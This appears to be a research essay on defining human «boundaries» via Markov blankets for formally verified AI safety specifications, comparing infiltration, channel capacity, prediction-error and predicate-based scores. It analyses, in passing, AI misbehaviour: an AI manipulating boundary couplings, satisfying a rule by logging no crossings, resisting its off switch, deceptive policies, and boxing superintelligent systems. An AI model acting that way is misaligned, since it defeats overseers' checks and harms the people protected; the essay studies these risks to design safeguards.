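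In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023), Abram Demski presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that movement defeats the whole approach of defining boundaries as Markov blankets. Suppose a worker stands in the middle of three blocks and steps left or right, towards whichever side somebody calls from. The engineers must decide in advance which blocks are inside her boundary at the next moment. If they choose both neighbours, the inside always includes an empty block, and if they choose one, she is outside her own boundary in half of the possible histories. They can't wait to see which way she goes, because a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities before the outcome is known. A variable for "her skin, wherever it is" would work, but engineers who can write that variable already have her in the model and don't need a blanket to find her.

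John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, replied that a blanket can consist of any quantity computed from the state, such as the temperature of the worker's skin, even though the skin's location keeps changing. Demski conceded that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption, but he noted that quantities computed this way may have no place in a causal graph, and Critch needs causes to tell inputs from outputs. To fix this, one commenter proposed building a coarser causal model on top of the physical one, in which changing a coarse variable always corresponds to some change in the physics. Critch's V, A, P and E are functions of the world state, so his definition allows them to move with the worker.

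Eisenstat's argument is a bigger problem for a theory of agents than for a safety specification. A theory should be able to define an agent without naming particular ones, but a specification only needs the worker to be in the model, and the engineers can put her there by hand. The blanket is then needed only to measure whether anything has got in.

The worker's matter also changes as she eats, breathes and sheds skin. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) handles this by giving every small element of a system a label (environment, boundary or interior) that can change over time. An element may not go straight from environment to interior, so a mouthful of bread has to be boundary for a while before it becomes interior.

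Letting the boundary follow the data also has risks. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) describes digital twins, which are continually updated models of physical systems, for machines on a communication network. Each twin periodically computes the conditional mutual information between its internal states and the candidates for its boundary, and drops candidates whose coupling has weakened. This suits a machine whose connections change often. Applied to a person, the same method could drop a foot under local anaesthetic from the boundary just when she cannot feel the crate. An AI could also deliberately weaken a coupling and then act on what was no longer protected. A specification therefore needs a rule for updating boundaries that the AI cannot manipulate through its own actions.

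The separation can also be a matter of degree. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a field that has a value between 0 and 1 at each point in space, according to how nearly independent inside and outside are there. A graded boundary can reflect the fact that skin separates inside from outside more fully than a garden fence does. To use one in a verifier, somebody still has to choose the value at which protection starts.

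### Cells, bodies, households and states

Each division of the variables into the four parts applies to one system. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes how each cell in a body has its own blanket while the cells together form a larger one, in which some cells make up the organism's interior and others its sensory or active surface. The chemistry inside a cell of the worker's retina is interior to the cell, could count as passive boundary for her body, and is interior to her household. A model of twenty workers needs twenty divisions of the same variables, and each worker is part of the environment of the other nineteen. If the specification also protects households and the firm, it needs further divisions for them.

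Dalrymple wanted the rule to cover boundaries "at various levels of the world-model", according to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. Protecting a boundary at one level can require breaking one at another. Immune cells destroy infected cells to keep the body alive, and firefighters break down a door to reach the person behind it. A commenter under the compilation doubted that any single rule could settle the conflicts between so many overlapping boundaries. He is probably right if the rule has to protect every boundary, because it would then forbid harmless acts such as scratching an itch. The engineers can avoid most of these conflicts by listing the protected systems and stating which takes priority over which, but those are moral choices that can't be derived from the mathematics of Markov blankets.

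Scale also limits what the model can express. A model of a country that contains only population totals and trade flows has no V for any particular worker, so nobody can use it to compute her infiltration. A model that included every person's interior would be far too large. Dalrymple thinks boundaries may help with this too. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he gives the example of a fluid, which engineers often model by dividing it into cells and tracking only the net flow across each cell's surface. A model of a city could treat the warehouse the same way, recording what goes in and out of its doors, while a separate, more detailed model covers the people inside. The verifier would then need a proof that a safe flow through the doors leaves everybody inside safe.

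### One clock for the whole world

Critch's formulas use a single "now" and "next" for the entire world. He knew that this ignores relativity and quantum mechanics but thought the concept was still useful, and for a warehouse it is. The length of the time step is a more immediate difficulty.

In Critch's scheme, an outside event needs at least two time steps to reach the interior legitimately, one to get to P and one to get from P to V. Suppose each step lasts a minute, and a manager shouts a warning that makes a worker change her plan within the same minute. The formula compares E at the start of the minute with V at the end, and P at the start contains no trace of the shout, so the formula counts an ordinary conversation as infiltration. Steps of a millisecond remove the problem, since the sound alone takes about nine milliseconds to travel three metres. But the whole model has to use steps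 short enough for its fastest process, so an eight-hour shift then has 28.8 million steps, and a model of a country over ten years has more than 300 billion.

A commenter under Critch's post found a related oddity when he modeled two agents talking to each other. A message and its reply could take several routes of different lengths, none of them a single step. In the usual set-up, where both agents act at once and then both observe, the exchange would take one step.

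Dalrymple called the global clock "clearly inadequate". He prefers a partial order of causal precedence, which he thought might be adequate for his purposes. In this order, one event comes before another only if the first could have affected the second. Two workers in different cities who never interact then have no common "now", and a slow process such as the ageing of a building need not be updated in step with somebody's nerves. This would require a new formula for infiltration, perhaps with "now" replaced by all the events that could have affected the one in question.

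Garrabrant wants to go further and remove time from the definition. In his comment on Critch's post, he argued that time and boundaries are both mostly a matter of screening off. The present separates the past from the future much as the interface separates the inside from the outside, so a definition of boundaries that assumes a clock takes for granted something similar to what it is trying to define. Dalrymple thought this approach was better still and would not be shocked if it proved crucial, but said that boundaries were even harder to work out in that setting. A first specification for a grid or a warehouse does not need a time-free definition.

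### In the modelling language or on top of it

The engineers could build a boundary into the language in which they write the world model, as a basic kind of object with an inside and an interface. Alternatively, they could write a causal model with no built-in notion of an inside, and add functions that compute V, A, P and E from its states.

Some mathematical models already have boundaries as basic parts. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a paper about agents embedded in larger worlds, defines a "boundaried Markov process" and compares it with open Markov processes, which have explicit boundary states where probability flows in and out. Dalrymple saw a safety advantage in building boundaries into the modelling language, because an AI system helping to write the model would be more likely to include morally relevant beings among its objects. It might also make modelling at several scales easier.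 But he mainly intended people to take part in building the model, and thought that boundaries could perhaps just as easily be a layer of interpretation over a neutral causal model. In 2024 he described working through both approaches as the frontier of the research.

Building boundaries into the modeling language can make violations impossible to express. If the grammar allows the environment to affect an interior only through the interface, no model can represent a stabbing, so infiltration is always zero and every policy passes. The language would need a special kind of event for breaches, and the engineers would have to specify which actions cause one. That would bring back the list of harms that boundaries were meant to replace. A neutral causal model needs no such list, provided that its mechanics are detailed enough to show a falling crate breaking a bone.

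The functions in the interpretive layer may be wrong. If the engineers leave the worker's left hand out of V, A and P, it becomes part of the environment, and the proof remains valid even if the robot crushes it. Reviewers need to be able to see what the layer includes, for example as an outline drawn over camera images of the warehouse, because a missing hand is easier to spot in a picture than in a formula.

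### Who draws the lines

Somebody or something has to write those functions for every protected person. Several recent projects let an algorithm do it. Beck and Ramstead's finds boundaries in recordings of a system's small-scale behaviour, with nobody marking the objects beforehand. It assumes that a few large-scale variables summarise the interior (v), the boundary (b) and the environment (e), and that these evolve as

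v′ = M₁v + M₂b + noise

b′ = M₃v + M₄b + M₅e + noise

e′ = M₆b + M₇e + noise

where the M's are matrices to be estimated. The first equation has no e and the last has no v, which is the blanket. (The boundary here has no separate active and passive parts.) The algorithm guesses which of the three groups drives each small element, estimates the large-scale variables and the matrices from that guess, revises the guess, and repeats.

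Even a small system contains a huge number of possible blankets, and finding them is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Beck and Ramstead therefore look for the division that gives the simplest account of the whole. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each test and kept the run that scored best on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity. On a simulated fuse, the labels followed the flame as it moved, even though the material in the flame kept changing. In some lower-scoring runs, the algorithm labelled the burnt stretch as the object instead.

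For Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, two ways of identifying the object kept coming up. The more common one treats whichever balls are moving as the object. The other treats the stationary balls in the middle as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both match how people see the toy, which the paper counts as a success. The result is less encouraging as a basis for a safety rule, because a verifier would have to know which of the two objects to protect.

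In a simulated cell, the algorithm labelled the simple early membrane and the more complex later one as separate objects, and did the same with the loose and the tight nucleus. That is reasonable if the aim is compact description, but a rule that protected a person as "this object" might stop protecting her once she had changed enough.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the same algorithm to the design of a cup, identifies the underlying issue, which is that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support most strongly, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. Beck and Ramstead say that their labels have no special metaphysical standing and are good if they help with prediction. The equations also cannot represent a breach, because they leave out the terms that infiltration measures. Such an algorithm could suggest where the worker's boundary lies,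 but the engineers would need a second model, with the missing terms restored, to find out whether anything had crossed it.

Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025) comes closer to Critch's version because it sorts variables into all four parts and accepts some leakage. His program groups variables that share information, tests whether each group's interior is independent of everything else up to a small tolerance ε, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. He ran it on simulations of simple controllers in a shared environment. The program soon merged agents that interacted or shared resources, as well as agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sun. It also often put variables that seldom changed in the wrong part.

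Two people carrying a crate together interact constantly, and twenty workers who stop at the same bell behave alike, so the method might merge either group into one agent. A specification that protected only the merged group might count an injury that one member inflicted on another as an internal matter. Zarncke says the method does not yet find agents in real-world data. It also needs to observe an agent's internals, which he notes is impossible for humans, although it may be possible for AI systems. The method is therefore least able to find human boundaries, which are the ones Dalrymple most wants to protect.

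People therefore have to draw the lines that matter most. This is fairly easy for bodies, since anyone can tell a worker from a forklift. Software that tracks people in camera images can keep each outline up to date, though its errors then add to the world model's uncertainty. Physical separation is less helpful for defining the boundaries of households and institutions. A commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue with Lakin suggested adopting the boundaries that the law already protects, such as property lines and municipal limits, since a system that matched them would also be easier to deploy. Legal boundaries vary from place to place, and some lines, such as when a foetus acquires a boundary of its own, are disputed everywhere. Each has to be settled before the verifier can run or anyone can decide how bad a crossing is.

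## From an information measure to a score for a violation

Even if everyone agrees on where the worker's boundary runs, the engineers still need a number for how badly a given history violates it. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* describes Dalrymple's night watchman, which needs such a number for every citizen, but doesn't include a way to calculate one. Infiltration is already part of the definition of a boundary, but it doesn't work as a score because it isn't defined for a single history and because the number of bits is a poor guide to harm.

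### One history has no infiltration

The features in the deontic sufficiency hypothesis each score a single history, but infiltration depends on a probability distribution over histories, so it cannot be computed from one history alone. For example, a history in which the crate falls and the worker's bone breaks can occur in a model where the bone's state matches the crate's 90% of the time, which gives an infiltration of 0.53 bits. The same history can occur in a model where the bone breaks half the time whether or not the crate falls, which gives an infiltration of zero.

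Unlike a probability, infiltration is also not an average of scores for single histories. If the chain holding the crate is certain to snap and the bone is then certain to break, infiltration is zero because nothing is uncertain. If the chain is certain to hold and the bone to stay whole, infiltration is zero again. But if engineers don't know which chain they have and give each even odds, infiltration is one bit, whereas an average of per-history scores would still be zero. The difference matters when the verifier takes the worst case over a credal set. For an average, the worst case over all mixtures of two distributions is always at one of the two, so the verifier only needs to check those. Infiltration can be zero at both distributions and positive at every mixture between them.

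Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, drew the general distinction for computer systems. They call a history a trace. A *trace property* is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system with the set of traces T satisfies it if T ⊆ P, meaning that each trace is acceptable by itself. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because a run's log is enough to judge that run. A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. One example is a limit on the average response time over all runs. Whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the other runs are.

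Security engineers met this problem early, as *non-interference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands would not change anything the second group observes. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference*, their paper also separated the model, which describes a system, from the policy, which defines its security requirements. Guaranteed-safe AI separates the world model from the safety specification in the same way.

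Suppose the worker wears an insulin pump with a radio receiver, and nobody else should be able to change her dose. In one run, somebody nearby transmits a command and the pump delivers two units. The log of this run is not enough to tell whether the transmission interfered with her dose. We also need a second run, identical except that nobody transmits. If the pump still delivers two units, the transmission made no difference. If it delivers one, the transmission doubled her dose.

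A verifier can handle such pairs by running two copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary property of the combination, in this case that the two doses never differ. This squares the number of states, so a model with a million states becomes one with a trillion.

Adding detail to the model causes a less obvious problem. Suppose an early model of the pump allows any dose from zero to five units at any time. Every dose that is possible with a transmission is also possible without one, so the model satisfies a version of non-interference that compares possible outcomes. A later model specifies that the pump obeys the radio. It allows only what the earlier model allowed, but it violates non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and point out that this kind of refinement never invalidates a trace property. A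 proof that the pump never delivers more than five units would therefore still hold for the later model. This makes trace properties considerably better suited to world models that start out deliberately loose, like the warehouse model that allows every path a worker could take.

Verifiers can still work with hyperproperties. Standard temporal logics, which specify how events unfold over time, refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) proposed logics that refer to several runs at once and gave an algorithm for checking them. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys a decade of further work. But a boundary specification written as a hyperproperty would be harder for people to review than a trace property, because when a trace property fails, the verifier can show a reviewer the one history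 that broke it, and the reviewer can decide whether that history really is unacceptable.

### Certain poison and harmless warmth

In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin proposes that infiltration measures how far something has pierced a person's boundary, and that low infiltration indicates that nothing has. A poisoning that is certain to happen is a counterexample to the claim about low infiltration. Lakin adds that the absence of piercing would cover a good part of safety but not all of it.

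Suppose an AI system controls the warehouse's ventilation, and its policy is to release an odourless gas at noon. The valve never fails, and the gas stops the worker's heart one step later. Neither the light at her eyes nor the sound at her ears changes, so nothing reaches her through her passive boundary. The valve is the only thing in the environment that affects her heart, and it is open with probability 1. The mutual information between two things can't exceed the uncertainty about either of them, so

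I(V′; E | V, A, P) ≤ H(E | V, A, P) = 0,

where E is the state of the valve and H is the uncertainty about it in bits. Infiltration is zero at the step in which she dies. It would also be zero if the gas killed only nine workers in ten, because the remaining uncertainty is about her body and knowing the valve's position does nothing to reduce it.

If the AI instead tossed a coin to decide whether to open the valve, and the gas always killed, infiltration would be one bit. A limit on infiltration would therefore favour an AI that always opened the valve over one that opened it half the time. Other cases have the same problem, because whatever the policy is certain to do is also certain in φ. However, Critch used infiltration to define how intact a boundary is, and treated the survival of the system inside it as a further condition.

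For the opposite case, suppose an oven on the far side of a wall is equally likely to be on or off. When it is on, its heat warms a muscle in the worker's arm by a hundredth of a degree, far too little for her to feel. If the model tracks her temperature exactly and nothing else changes it, the temperature shows whether the oven is on, so infiltration is one bit, nearly twice the 0.53 bits from the crate that broke her foot. If the engineers record temperatures only to the nearest tenth of a degree, infiltration may be zero.

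A specification that kept infiltration near zero could thus forbid the oven and allow the gas. The first error, forbidding too much, is familiar in computer security. Purdue University's *Noninterference and nondeducability* notes that non-interference is often too strong and gives the example of a password. A login screen has to show whether a guess was right, so what it shows depends on the secret. The remedy is "declassification", a list of the information that is allowed out, but the notes call writing such policies impractical, especially for large programs. The equivalent list for a body would have to include warmth, vibration, background radiation and much else. Borrowing a definition from security would not settle what to write either. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found that formally verified systems use distinct versions of non-interference, often with small variations that make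 it harder to tell what each one implies.

### Candidates for a better score

Besides Lakin's infiltration, two scores in the table have a published source: Dalrymple's definition in terms of prediction error, and the probability of harm above a do-nothing baseline, which the ARIA programme's current thesis gives as an example. The rest are extrapolations from information theory, program verification and Critch's definition of a living system, and the people who developed those ideas did not propose them. The numbers are for the gas and the oven above.

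| Score | Certain poison | Harmless warmth | Can it judge one history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
| Channel capacity | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| Information score for one history | 0 bits | 1 bit | Only relative to a distribution |
| Prediction error against a fixed model of ordinary life | about 20 bits | about 0.002 bits | Yes |
| State predicate, such as "heart stopped" | true | false | Yes |
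| Continued viability | lost | kept | Yes, with a fixed decision rule |
| Probability of harm above the baseline | up by 100 percentage points | no change | No, but the harm inside it can |

**Interventions and channel capacity.** Infiltration misses the certain poisoning because it measures correlation, and something that never varies can't correlate with anything. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argued that an earlier security theory was really about shared information, and developed a theory of information flow instead. He found the proper treatment of causes in it "very tricky". In a world model, engineers can test for causes by intervening on the valve, setting it to open, then to closed, and comparing what happens to the worker. Channel capacity, a systematic version of this test, is the largest mutual information that any probability distribution over the valve's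 positions would produce. By this measure, the gas scores one bit even if the policy is certain to release it, and the crate scores 0.53 bits however rarely it falls.

The oven still scores one bit, so capacity still doesn't separate influence from harm. Capacity also depends on the physical channel rather than the AI's policy. A valve that the AI never opens has the same capacity as one it opens every day at noon, so a limit on capacity would reject every policy in a building with a gas supply. Capacity is more useful for listing the dangerous channels into a person before anybody chooses a policy.

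**An information score for one history.** Infiltration is the average, over histories, of

i = log₂ [ Pr(V′ | V, A, P, E) / Pr(V′ | V, A, P) ],

so engineers could use i itself as the feature. In the crate example, a history in which the crate falls and the bone breaks scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. A history in which the crate stays up and the bone stays whole also scores 0.85 bits, because the bone again did what the crate predicted. A crate that falls and breaks nothing scores −2.32. A score that rates a broken foot the same as an ordinary afternoon is no use to a verifier. Certain poison still scores zero, and to compute any of these numbers the engineers need the whole distribution anyway.

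**Prediction error.** Replying to questions under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple gave a definition that differs importantly from infiltration. He compares two simplified models of a person that divide the world into the same parts. The first allows influence only through the interface, and the second allows any influence. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's, compared with not taking the action.

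His examples refer to typical human behaviour, which suggests fitting the first model to ordinary life and then keeping it fixed. Suppose that model gives a one-in-a-million chance that the worker's heart stops at noon. If it does stop, the surprise under the first model is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. The second model, which includes the valve, predicted this with certainty, so the gap is about 20 bits. In the oven case, if her muscle temperature ordinarily varies by about 0.2 degrees, a shift of a hundredth of a degree worsens the prediction by about two thousandths of a bit. The definition handles both cases well and can score a single history, but only if the first model stays fixed. If the engineers refitted it to each policy, it would assign a high probability to a death at noon, and the gap would shrink to zero.

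Dalrymple tried the definition on harder cases. Ordinary speech that distracts somebody probably does not pierce the boundary, because it uses the normal route through the senses, but a sound loud enough to cause damage does. Pouring concrete around an occupied house probably pierces it, because people can typically walk to nearby streets and the person inside no longer can. If she was already effectively imprisoned, more concrete adds no error. This is uncomfortable, because it gives people less protection the worse their situation already is.

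Surprise also does not measure harm. If the ordinary model gives a beating a probability of one in a hundred in a rough district and one in a million elsewhere, the same injuries score under 7 bits in the first place and about 20 in the second. A paralysed woman walking again after an operation would also score high, so the score needs something else to distinguish cures from injuries.

A **plain state predicate** is a statement about the state of the world that is either true or false, such as "a bone in her foot is broken" or "something has penetrated her skin by more than a millimetre". It can be evaluated on each history alone, people can read it, and it gives the right answer for both the gas and the oven.

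The drawback is that somebody has to choose the predicates and their thresholds. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked which toxins, in what quantity, count as a violation, and whether exhaled carbon dioxide or a little ethanol would be acceptable. Workplace exposure limits already exist for many chemicals, which makes this less daunting than defining harm in general, but those limits come from toxicology, not from the definition of a boundary. Surgery also penetrates the skin, so the predicate needs an exception for crossings that the person has permitted.

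**Continued viability.** A more general test would be whether the person is still functioning afterwards. Critch's definition of a living system offers a basis for this test, because it requires the system's decision process to keep itself going. He also uses the decision process to distinguish a crossing from a violation. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and decides to open the membrane, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it, so infiltration could be high even though nobody has done anything wrong.

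With viability as the score, engineers could allow surgery and forbid the gas without a list of toxins. But the score could miss a broken foot or a stolen kidney, because the injured person goes on living and making decisions. Engineers would also have to choose the decision rule, and a flexible enough rule would fit a drugged worker who agrees to anything, making her agreement look like her own decision. The reader who asked about toxins also asked whether euthanasia would always count as a violation if bodily boundaries depend on life continuing.

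**Probability of harm above the baseline.** Ammann's example of a specification, a limit on harm relative to doing nothing, was the ARIA programme's published position as of May 2026. It is the closest thing to a formal successor to Dalrymple's definition, but it doesn't mention boundaries, and it needs a predicate to define "harmful outcome".

The verifier has to compare the risk if the AI acts with the risk if it does nothing, separately under each probability distribution in the credal set. Suppose the engineers don't know whether this will be a bad year for flu. In a mild year, the probability that a worker falls seriously ill is 1% if the AI does nothing and 1.5% if it acts. In a bad year, the figures are 3% and 3.1%. Comparing the worst case for each option gives an increase of 0.1 percentage points, but acting would add 0.5 points in a mild year.

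The baseline has the same weakness as Dalrymple's concrete example. If a criminal has already rigged a second valve to open at noon, the worker dies whether or not the AI opens the first, so the AI's measured contribution is zero. An absolute limit on her probability of dying would reject opening the first valve, but it would also reject every other policy that failed to save her.

### A limit on the probability of a named event

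The most defensible of these options combines the last column of the table with a probability. For each protected person i, the engineers name a predicate Dᵢ, a time T and a limit p, and the verifier has to show that

max over φ of Pr_φ( Dᵢ becomes true at some step up to T ) ≤ p,

where φ ranges over the distributions that the policy can produce under the credal set. In the language of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, the feature for person i is 0 if Dᵢ stays false until T and −1 if it doesn't. The limit itself is still a hyperproperty, since one bad history doesn't refute a probability of one in a million. But the probability is an average over histories that people can inspect one at a time, so the problem with mixtures does not arise. The boundary keeps a smaller role than Critch's mathematics might suggest. It tells the engineers which variables belong to the worker, and Dᵢ is a statement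 about those variables.

In the warehouse, an absolute limit is better than a comparison with doing nothing, because it avoids arguments about what doing nothing means. In a city, an absolute limit may be impossible to meet. If one resident in a hundred breaks a bone each year whatever the AI does, no policy can keep the rate below one in a thousand. The engineers would then have to limit the increase over the baseline and accept that people who would be harmed anyway lose some protection.

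The time T has to be explicit because small risks accumulate. A limit of one in a million per shift allows a risk of about 1% over a career of 10,000 shifts. The choice of T also affects which events to name. If a robot stirs up asbestos dust, the illness may take decades to appear, so a policy judged on illness during the shift would pass. "Asbestos fibres have reached the worker's lungs" can become true within minutes. Boundary crossings usually happen well before the damage shows, so engineers who name crossings can use a model that covers one shift instead of one that may have to cover the rest of the worker's life.

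## The argument that boundaries are easier to specify than values

A limit on the probability of named events still needs people to choose the events, set the thresholds and list the exceptions. That is a lot of judgement for a rule that Dalrymple favoured because it would need little. His case for boundaries over human values, spread across posts and comments from 2022 and 2023, comes down to five premises:

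1. A first system has to prevent catastrophe and need not bring about everything that people value.
2. Boundaries are natural abstractions, meaning summaries that different observers would find in the same data, so engineers can locate them from causal structure without asking what anybody wants.
3. Prohibitions are shorter than ideals, and people can review them as they review laws or computer code.
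4. Boundaries keep their meaning when the AI's concepts change.
5. Capable AI systems would resist a rule about boundaries less than they would resist corrigibility.

### A smaller job for the first system

In *AI Neorealism* (2022), Dalrymple asks how to build an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without adding catastrophic risks of its own. Aligning an AI with human values, "including all that is good and beautiful", is a different question, which he thinks is probably not on the critical path. He also holds that an AI strategy has to look better than the alternatives to a weighted majority of the people who make the important decisions about AI, judged by their own preferences. They are more likely to agree that nobody should be killed than to agree on what a good life is.

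Part of his reasoning is the deliberately pessimistic assumption that when several systems could score equally well on a training objective, developers will get whichever is worst for humanity's survival. The milder results of training so far offer little reassurance, because training may start to favour different solutions as systems grow. Under his assumption, an AI that had learned human values from examples would match the examples but go badly wrong in situations they didn't cover.

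The assumption is an equally serious problem for boundaries. If many policies leave every boundary intact, engineers have to plan for the worst of them, including any harm that the list of forbidden features omits. Dalrymple's post describes one such harm, an "economic squeeze" in which AI systems acquire nearly all the means of production through individually innocent transactions, until people have little say over the future. He thought a single AI might do this, especially if its developers had succeeded in training it not to use force against humans. So the specification for a first system can cover much less than human values, but it probably has to cover more than bodily safety.

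### Whether different observers would draw the same lines

Dalrymple took the phrase "natural abstraction" from John Wentworth. Temperature is an example. Two laboratories that had never been in contact would both arrive at it, because a few numbers such as temperature and pressure capture nearly everything that trillions of gas molecules can do to an object a metre away. Dalrymple hoped that the outline of a body was also a natural abstraction. Twenty warehouse workers may disagree about how warm the building should be, but they will agree about where each of their bodies ends. If the premise is right, an AI that had no interest in people would identify the same outlines.

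In a comment on Dalrymple's *Reframing inner alignment* (2022), Alex Turner wrote that there very probably exist policies that do harm while causing the scoring function to indicate that all is well. Dalrymple agreed that this was true of most scoring functions. He replied that the approach requires natural abstractions that "robustly pick out at least the worst stuff" to exist, and requires humans to discover them.

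Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) considers what follows if natural abstraction fails. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal terms might be too long to fit in the system, and full value alignment would be impossible. Boundaries would then be untranslatable too, at least into a world model the AI had learned for itself. The case for boundaries over values therefore requires natural abstraction to hold for bodies but less well for goodness.

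Nobody has yet shown that the argument holds for bodies. Algorithms that look for boundaries in raw data have worked on simulated flames, toys and simple controllers, but even there they sometimes found two candidate objects or merged two agents into one. Software that tracks people on camera does far better, but it usually learns from outlines that people drew, so its results are not independent of human judgment.

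For institutions, the premise looks false. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* proposed adopting legal boundaries because someone has to choose such lines by preference. He guessed that boundaries with a single intuitive answer might be enough for preserving life, but his own hard cases include the foetus and euthanasia, which are matters of life and death.

Dalrymple has since qualified the premise. In January 2026 he talked with a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, who uses the pseudonym Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026). He called individuals with no overlap "an important approximation for many purposes" and said that all the value and meaning come from the overlap between systems. The approximation is very good for two workers in an aisle but much worse for a family.

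### Short rules and long definitions

A prohibition can take less information to specify than a ranking of outcomes. In a toy world model with 1,000 possible histories, marking every history as allowed or forbidden takes at most 1,000 bits, while ranking them all from best to worst takes log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,500. A verifier needs only to know which histories are allowed, but an AI that maximises human values needs something like the ranking, because it has to know which of two good histories is better.

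Boundaries are easier to specify because they don't require ranking outcomes, not because they are prohibitions. "Let nobody be unhappy" is a prohibition, but specifying it is as hard as defining happiness. Even "Do not break into anyone's body without permission" requires someone to define a body, breaking in and permission, and the definition of permission has to deal with children, coma patients and people under threat.

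Reviewers can also misjudge short formulas. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but automated testing then showed that a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. The same tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones caused by copy-and-paste errors.

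A boundary rule could easily have the same flaw. For example, an AI could satisfy a sensible-sounding rule like "Every crossing in the AI's log has a matching permission" by logging no crossings.

This weakens the comparison with code review. The comparison with law is also imperfect, because a statute can leave a term like "reasonable force" for a judge to interpret in each case, whereas engineers must finish defining their terms before they run a verifier.

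### When the AI's concepts change

In *Reframing inner alignment*, Dalrymple hoped that a boundary could still be found in a world model with unfamiliar concepts. He wanted a safety property that still works "relative to alien and shifting predictive ontologies", where an ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world.

One mathematical reason for the hope is that infiltration, unlike dignity, has a known formula whose result does not depend on how the quantities are encoded. Infiltration is a conditional mutual information, so it stays exactly the same if a retrained model stores the worker's temperature in kelvin, or replaces twelve numbers about her foot with twelve others from which the originals can be computed.

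This stops working when the new quantities mix things that the old ones kept separate. Suppose the old model stores the worker's position x and the robot's position y along an aisle, and the new one stores the midpoint m = (x + y)/2 and the gap g = x − y. No information is lost, because x = m + g/2 and y = m − g/2. But m and g each depend on both positions, so sorting these two variables into interior, boundary and environment cannot put the worker's position in one part and the robot's in another. Somebody has to find the formula for x first. Dalrymple accepted that developers who use a neural network to simulate the world need this step, which he called ontology identification. Boundaries then have the advantage that developers know what causal pattern to look for, although a large network has an enormous number of combinations to search.

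Another difficulty arises if an AI can predict humans very well. In their dialogue, Dalrymple suggested to Lakin that boundaries could identify humans as players in a cooperative game even if the AI modelled them so well that it saw them as "NPCs", the computer-controlled characters in a video game. Lakin thought the idea of a boundary would stop making sense in that case, because other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state.

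Critch's formulas can give zero exfiltration even after a person has lost her privacy. Suppose an AI has scanned the worker's brain and can simulate it perfectly from then on, so that the AI's memory, which is part of E, always contains a copy of V. Exfiltration is high during the scan and zero afterwards, because V adds nothing to what E already contains. Her skin still keeps things out, so the physical part of the boundary survives, but an algorithm searching for her interior from correlations alone would have two equally good candidates, V and the AI's copy of it.

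### Corrigibility and value learning

Dalrymple's January 2023 comment, reproduced in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, called corrigibility "anti-natural" and "buck-passing". By "anti-natural" he means that capable agents would tend to resist it. For example, an AI that cares only about delivering crates has a reason to interfere with its off switch, because it would deliver fewer crates if someone switched it off. Corrigibility is presumably buck-passing because it leaves whoever controls the AI to decide what is safe. In *AI Neorealism* he also worries that AIs that accept correction may be unable to make credible promises to one another, and that militaries relying on such AIs may decide to strike first if new weapons favour the attacker.

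Boundaries can also get in the way of an AI that is moving crates. If the shortest route runs through a neighbour's locked garage, the AI has a reason to break the lock. The difference has to be that agents would accept a rule about boundaries for reasons of their own. Dalrymple told Vals that he expects independent minds to discover and broadly agree on principles that value non-coercion. That is a conjecture about minds that do not exist yet, and an AI far stronger than everyone around it would gain little from the agreement.

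The premise matters less in a guaranteed-safe design than in training, because the verifier rejects any policy that would violate boundaries, whether or not the AI wants to respect them. In August 2023 Dalrymple described keeping superintelligent systems in a box and extracting only plans for bounded tasks that verifiably leave "the natural boundaries of humans" alone. He said this could work even if the AI systems never valued humans as ends in themselves, which is the main contrast with value learning. He expected this approach to handle deception too. A dangerous deceptive policy must do something bad in some history, so a specification can catch it by scoring what happens, without looking for deception inside the AI.

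Erik Jenner pointed out that this makes the specification responsible for problems that researchers usually treat as part of training. He is right, and this also makes corrigibility look less hopeless than the comparison suggests. "The system shuts down by midnight with probability at least 0.999" is easy to state over histories, but a general willingness to accept corrections that nobody has thought of yet is hard to specify.

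### What language models change

Dalrymple made this case when it seemed that either someone would have to write human values as a formula or an AI would have to infer them from behaviour. Language models now interpret informal descriptions of values well. In the conversation with Vals, Dalrymple called natural language the most effective way to tell models how people would like them to be, better than writing reward specifications or giving rewards directly. Developers can write their principles in prose and have a model grade behaviour against them. For training, this removes most of the advantage of a concept that is easy to formalise.

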